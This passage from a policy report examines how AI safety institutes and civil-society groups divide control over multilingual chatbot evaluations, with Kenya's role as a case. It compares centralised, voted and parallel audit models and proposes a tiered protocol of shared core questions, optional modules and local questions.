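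### Kenya's part in the joint tests

These patterns could simply reflect a lack of money. To check, Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten member institutes did in the three joint tests that the international network of AI safety institutes had published. These were a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual test in February 2025 and a test of AI agents in July 2025. In all three, the institutes that led the test also ran the models and built the analysis tools.

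In the multilingual test, Kenya's institute marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, while Singapore ran every language on its own platform and wrote the marking guide. Kenya did much more in the agent test, where it built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools they needed. It also translated the tasks into Kiswahili, marked the results and helped to analyse the cybersecurity tests. Kenyan staff are co-authors of both reports.

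Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, and the scoring followed Singapore's guide. Australia, France and South Korea also contributed substantially to the design without leading the exercise, but all three have documented runs of their own, and Kenya has none. Kenya could add a kind of harm that mattered to Kenyans, but there is no sign that it could decide how to score that harm or repeat the test afterwards.

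Money can't be the whole explanation, because Canada is rich and also has no documented runs in any of the exercises. It translated and marked Cantonese and Farsi in the first of the two later tests and Farsi in the second. Both Canada and Kenya may have preferred that role.

Adan and colleagues also point out that the LLM judges in the agent test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the languages of people with little or no control over the exercise. No Indian institute took part. In the earlier multilingual test, however, the judge did worst in Japanese, although Japan co-led the exercise, and Kiswahili was among the languages in which it was most reliable. Giving Kenya more control might help it find such errors sooner, but these results are weak evidence that a lack of control caused the errors.

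The study's main limitation is that it relies on public documents. An official report may describe the leaders' work in detail and mention a partner's only briefly, so Kenya could have run models without anyone recording it. The documents also don't show whether Kenya asked to run the tests and was refused. Adan and colleagues spoke informally with people from several projects, but only to check their reading of the documents, and they plan proper interviews. Three researchers classified every project separately and then discussed their differences, but they don't report how often they disagreed at first.

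The twelve projects are also not a representative sample, because the study could not include projects that left little public trace. Two of the three joint tests are among the twelve because Kenya took part in them, so the second part of the study is not an independent check on the first.

### The case for central coordination

Singapore's control over the multilingual test was an advantage because the same models were tested in every language under the same conditions, and every rater used the same guide.

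Small groups may also be glad to leave some of the work to others. Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, and many described a lack of computing power as a major obstacle. Access to commercial models through an API can cost thousands of dollars. These limits matter less for an audit of public chatbots, which a group can run by hand on free accounts, but few small groups have a statistician.

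Some prompts are also too dangerous to share widely. Questions about biological weapons can contain details that would help an attacker, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that each additional translator or annotation service adds a risk of leaks. Export controls may also restrict who can read these questions. A coalition should keep such prompts within a small vetted team, but these risks don't justify the same restriction on questions about voter registration.

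A central team can run a test without deciding what counts as harm. It could send a Kenyan group's prompts to the chatbots and return the complete answers for the group to mark using its own guide. Test conditions would stay consistent across the coalition. The Kenyan group would still depend on the central team to repeat the test, unless it had its own access to the same chatbots.

### Central rules, a members' vote or parallel audits

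The European Social Survey is the most centralised of the models that audit groups might copy. Its central team writes the questions, approves adaptations, and sets rules for sampling and fieldwork that every country has to follow. National teams can comment on drafts, and outside researchers can apply to design modules that change from round to round. This works well for a survey with stable public funding. It would be harder to deal with a volunteer group that broke a rule because it ran out of money, since excluding the group might leave the audit with nobody in that country.

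In the International Social Survey Programme, a group drawn from several countries drafts each year's module of questions, and a general meeting of all the members votes on them. Members pay their own costs and usually add the module, which takes about 15 minutes, to a survey they already run. A coalition without a large funder could copy this arrangement fairly easily.

Voting on the common standard doesn't guarantee that it will cover every country's concerns. If twelve of fifteen members are European, the other three could lose every vote on whether to ask about mobile-money fraud. The coalition could prevent this by reserving a few questions for each region. Other members could edit those questions for clarity but not remove them.

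Public auditors have tried a looser arrangement. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) describes how twelve national audit institutions examined their own governments' readiness for AI between May 2024 and December 2025, with Israel's institution coordinating. Each institution voted for topics on an online form. The project turned the nine chosen topics into more than 92 questions, some yes-or-no or numerical and others open. It later grouped the open answers under common terms, and in January 2026 sent the full draft to all participants for comments.

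The auditors kept much of their freedom, but this made their results harder to compare. Some could not get answers to every question. AI infrastructure was harder to compare because countries measured it differently, and Switzerland's strategy covered only its federal administration, not the whole country. When the joint report came out in March 2026, its appendix included national reports from six countries. Another institution planned to publish by the end of 2026, and several had not confirmed that they would publish.

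EUROSAI's experience shows that a dozen organisations can choose topics together and still write their own reports. But those organisations were public bodies with staff and official mandates, and they were auditing governments rather than chatbots. It is less certain that campaign groups could keep up ten meetings and a year and a half of work.

### What the New Delhi commitments leave to others

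AI developers have also promised to do more testing in other languages. At a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, India's government announced two voluntary commitments by leading AI companies. According to The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026), the companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Indian developers such as Sarvam AI. They committed to publish anonymised information on how people use AI and to strengthen "multilingual and contextual evaluations".

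According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), the companies are to work with governments and "local ecosystems" on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for underrepresented languages and cultures. They keep "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies". They are expected to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme. Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) notes that the announcement included no measures of success or arrangements for oversight.

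Under these terms, a civil society group could write questions or supply language experts, but nothing in these accounts gives it a right to test a model, choose the scoring or publish the results. In the African study's terms, outside groups might gain some influence over content while the companies kept control of the framework and the infrastructure. The Frontier Model Forum calls government AI institutes "natural partners" for developing tests in local languages, and gives campaign groups no comparable role.

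Working with developers can still be useful. Bhatia and colleagues describe how Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built a set of tests with community health workers in India, who knew which terms people use and how long they like answers to be. But Bhatia and colleagues also want evaluations that are independent of the companies, and point out that existing access schemes let companies choose their own evaluators. They call for companies to publish their own test results regularly, and for legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

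The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) finds that governments increasingly recognise the need for AI in local languages, but don't yet require developers to build it, test it or remedy the harm when it fails. Outside groups that want a say in the common standard will therefore mostly have to organise it themselves.

### A small core with optional modules

A tiered protocol could give groups common results without letting one of them decide everything. With the 120 answers per group from the earlier example and four chatbots, it might look like this:

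| Part | Questions | Who writes them and the marking guide | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 15 | All groups, by vote, with places reserved for each region | Every group |
| Module | 10 | One group leads each module | Any group that chooses it |
| Local | 5 | Each group for itself | That group |

A Kenyan group could lead a module on mobile-money fraud. It would write the questions, define a harmful answer and settle disputes about marking. Groups in Ghana and the Philippines that chose the module would follow the Kenyan guide, just as the Kenyan group follows the common guide for the core. Groups could also form around a shared language problem, such as the use of several scripts, which Bhatia and colleagues suggest as one basis for networks. If many groups adopted a module, they could vote to move some of its questions into the core for the next round.

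Adan and colleagues propose conditions for joint tests that would also suit the rest of the protocol. Each participant should lead at least one part, including the scoring, and have direct access to the models. The terms of access should be in writing and last several years. Participants should be free to publish separately and to keep using the datasets and tools they helped build. The coalition should also share the cost of translation, so that groups working in English pay part of it.

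Control over publication needs some limits. In the earlier example of five countries, the average fault rate was 45 per cent. If the group with 60 per cent saw its result and withdrew, the average would fall to 41 per cent. Groups could avoid this by agreeing before the test to hand over their core answers and marks, whatever the results. Each group would still decide when to publish its national findings and whether to publish its local results. If a group has to withdraw because publishing has become dangerous, the coalition should say that a result is missing.

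The evidence for such a protocol is indirect. Election researchers already add a common module to their national surveys, and the European broadcasters combined a shared core with custom questions. Kenya's fraud tasks show that a participant can add local risks to an international test. A challenge in nine Asian countries, cited by the Frontier Model Forum, also shows this. Over 350 participants elicited more than 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) shows that tests with local content can use common tools. It puts India-specific tests, each with its own data and scoring, on an open platform built by the UK's AI institute.

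None of these projects compared a tiered protocol with a fully central or fully local one, so they show that the parts are feasible but not that a tiered protocol works better than either alternative. The Frontier Model Forum also proposes tiers, but it ranks languages rather than questions. High-priority languages would get full tests, others would get basic ones, and those with little data would get a minimum safety check. That may be a sensible way for a developer to ration its effort, but an audit meant to find out who gets worse service would then collect the least evidence about some of the people most likely to be affected.

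A coalition could learn from its first two rounds by recording how many hours each group spent, how many groups chose a module led by someone else, and which groups could repeat the core a year later without new money. If every popular module came from the two richest members, the protocol would have changed procedures without much changing who holds power.
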